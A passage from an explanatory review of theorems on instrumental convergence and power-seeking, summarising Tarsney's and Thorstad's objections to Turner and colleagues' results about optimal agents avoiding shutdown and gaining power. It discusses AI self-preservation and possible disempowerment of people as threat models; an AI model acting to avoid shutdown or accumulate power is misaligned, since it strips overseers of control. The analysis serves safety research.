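An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that gives it a better chance of the best outcome. Which position more agents would prefer depends on which kind of goal is more common.

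Tarsney concludes that his results predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. They predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable things. In the small example with uniform rewards, if others defeat a third of attempts to reach the junction and leave the agent with 0, the second move is optimal for 1/2 of draws instead of 3/4, even though nobody closes any end states. The prediction is therefore most reliable when other agents can no longer do much to stop the one seeking power.

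One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, but only while the others keep deferring. If one insisted on anchovies every week, the rest might stop. Tarsney, like Turner and colleagues, leaves open when seeking power requires taking it from others.

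### What the counts say about real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these counts depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If one accepts this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, so it also gives little reason to think the agent will avoid shutdown.

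Modelling other agents raises the same difficulty, because adding a neighbour's memory to the state multiplies the number of states. In the small example, suppose the first move leads to a person who will permanently remember one of nine messages, chosen by the agent. If the state records the message, that side has nine end states and the junction's side has three. With independent rewards, the share of draws that favour the junction falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The drop comes from counting goals about what the person remembers, which an agent might not care about.

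Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about how that agent will behave. A person who would help an old woman cross the street could have had values that favoured robbing her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help, but it doesn't follow that the person came close to having such values. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know which goals training is likely to produce, and the theorem does not model training. Turner and colleagues partly concede this by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

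A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), answers a different objection, that real agents are rarely optimal. It extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The argument still requires that rearranging the agent's rewards would redirect the agent towards the larger set of outcomes. This condition can fail if people close off whichever options the agent values most.

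Finally, Thorstad points out that an agent could tend to avoid shutdown without tending to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorem is also about agents that pursue a known reward function, so it leaves out the robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game, which is that the human knows something the robot does not. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who got rid of the other hunter could never earn more than 3.
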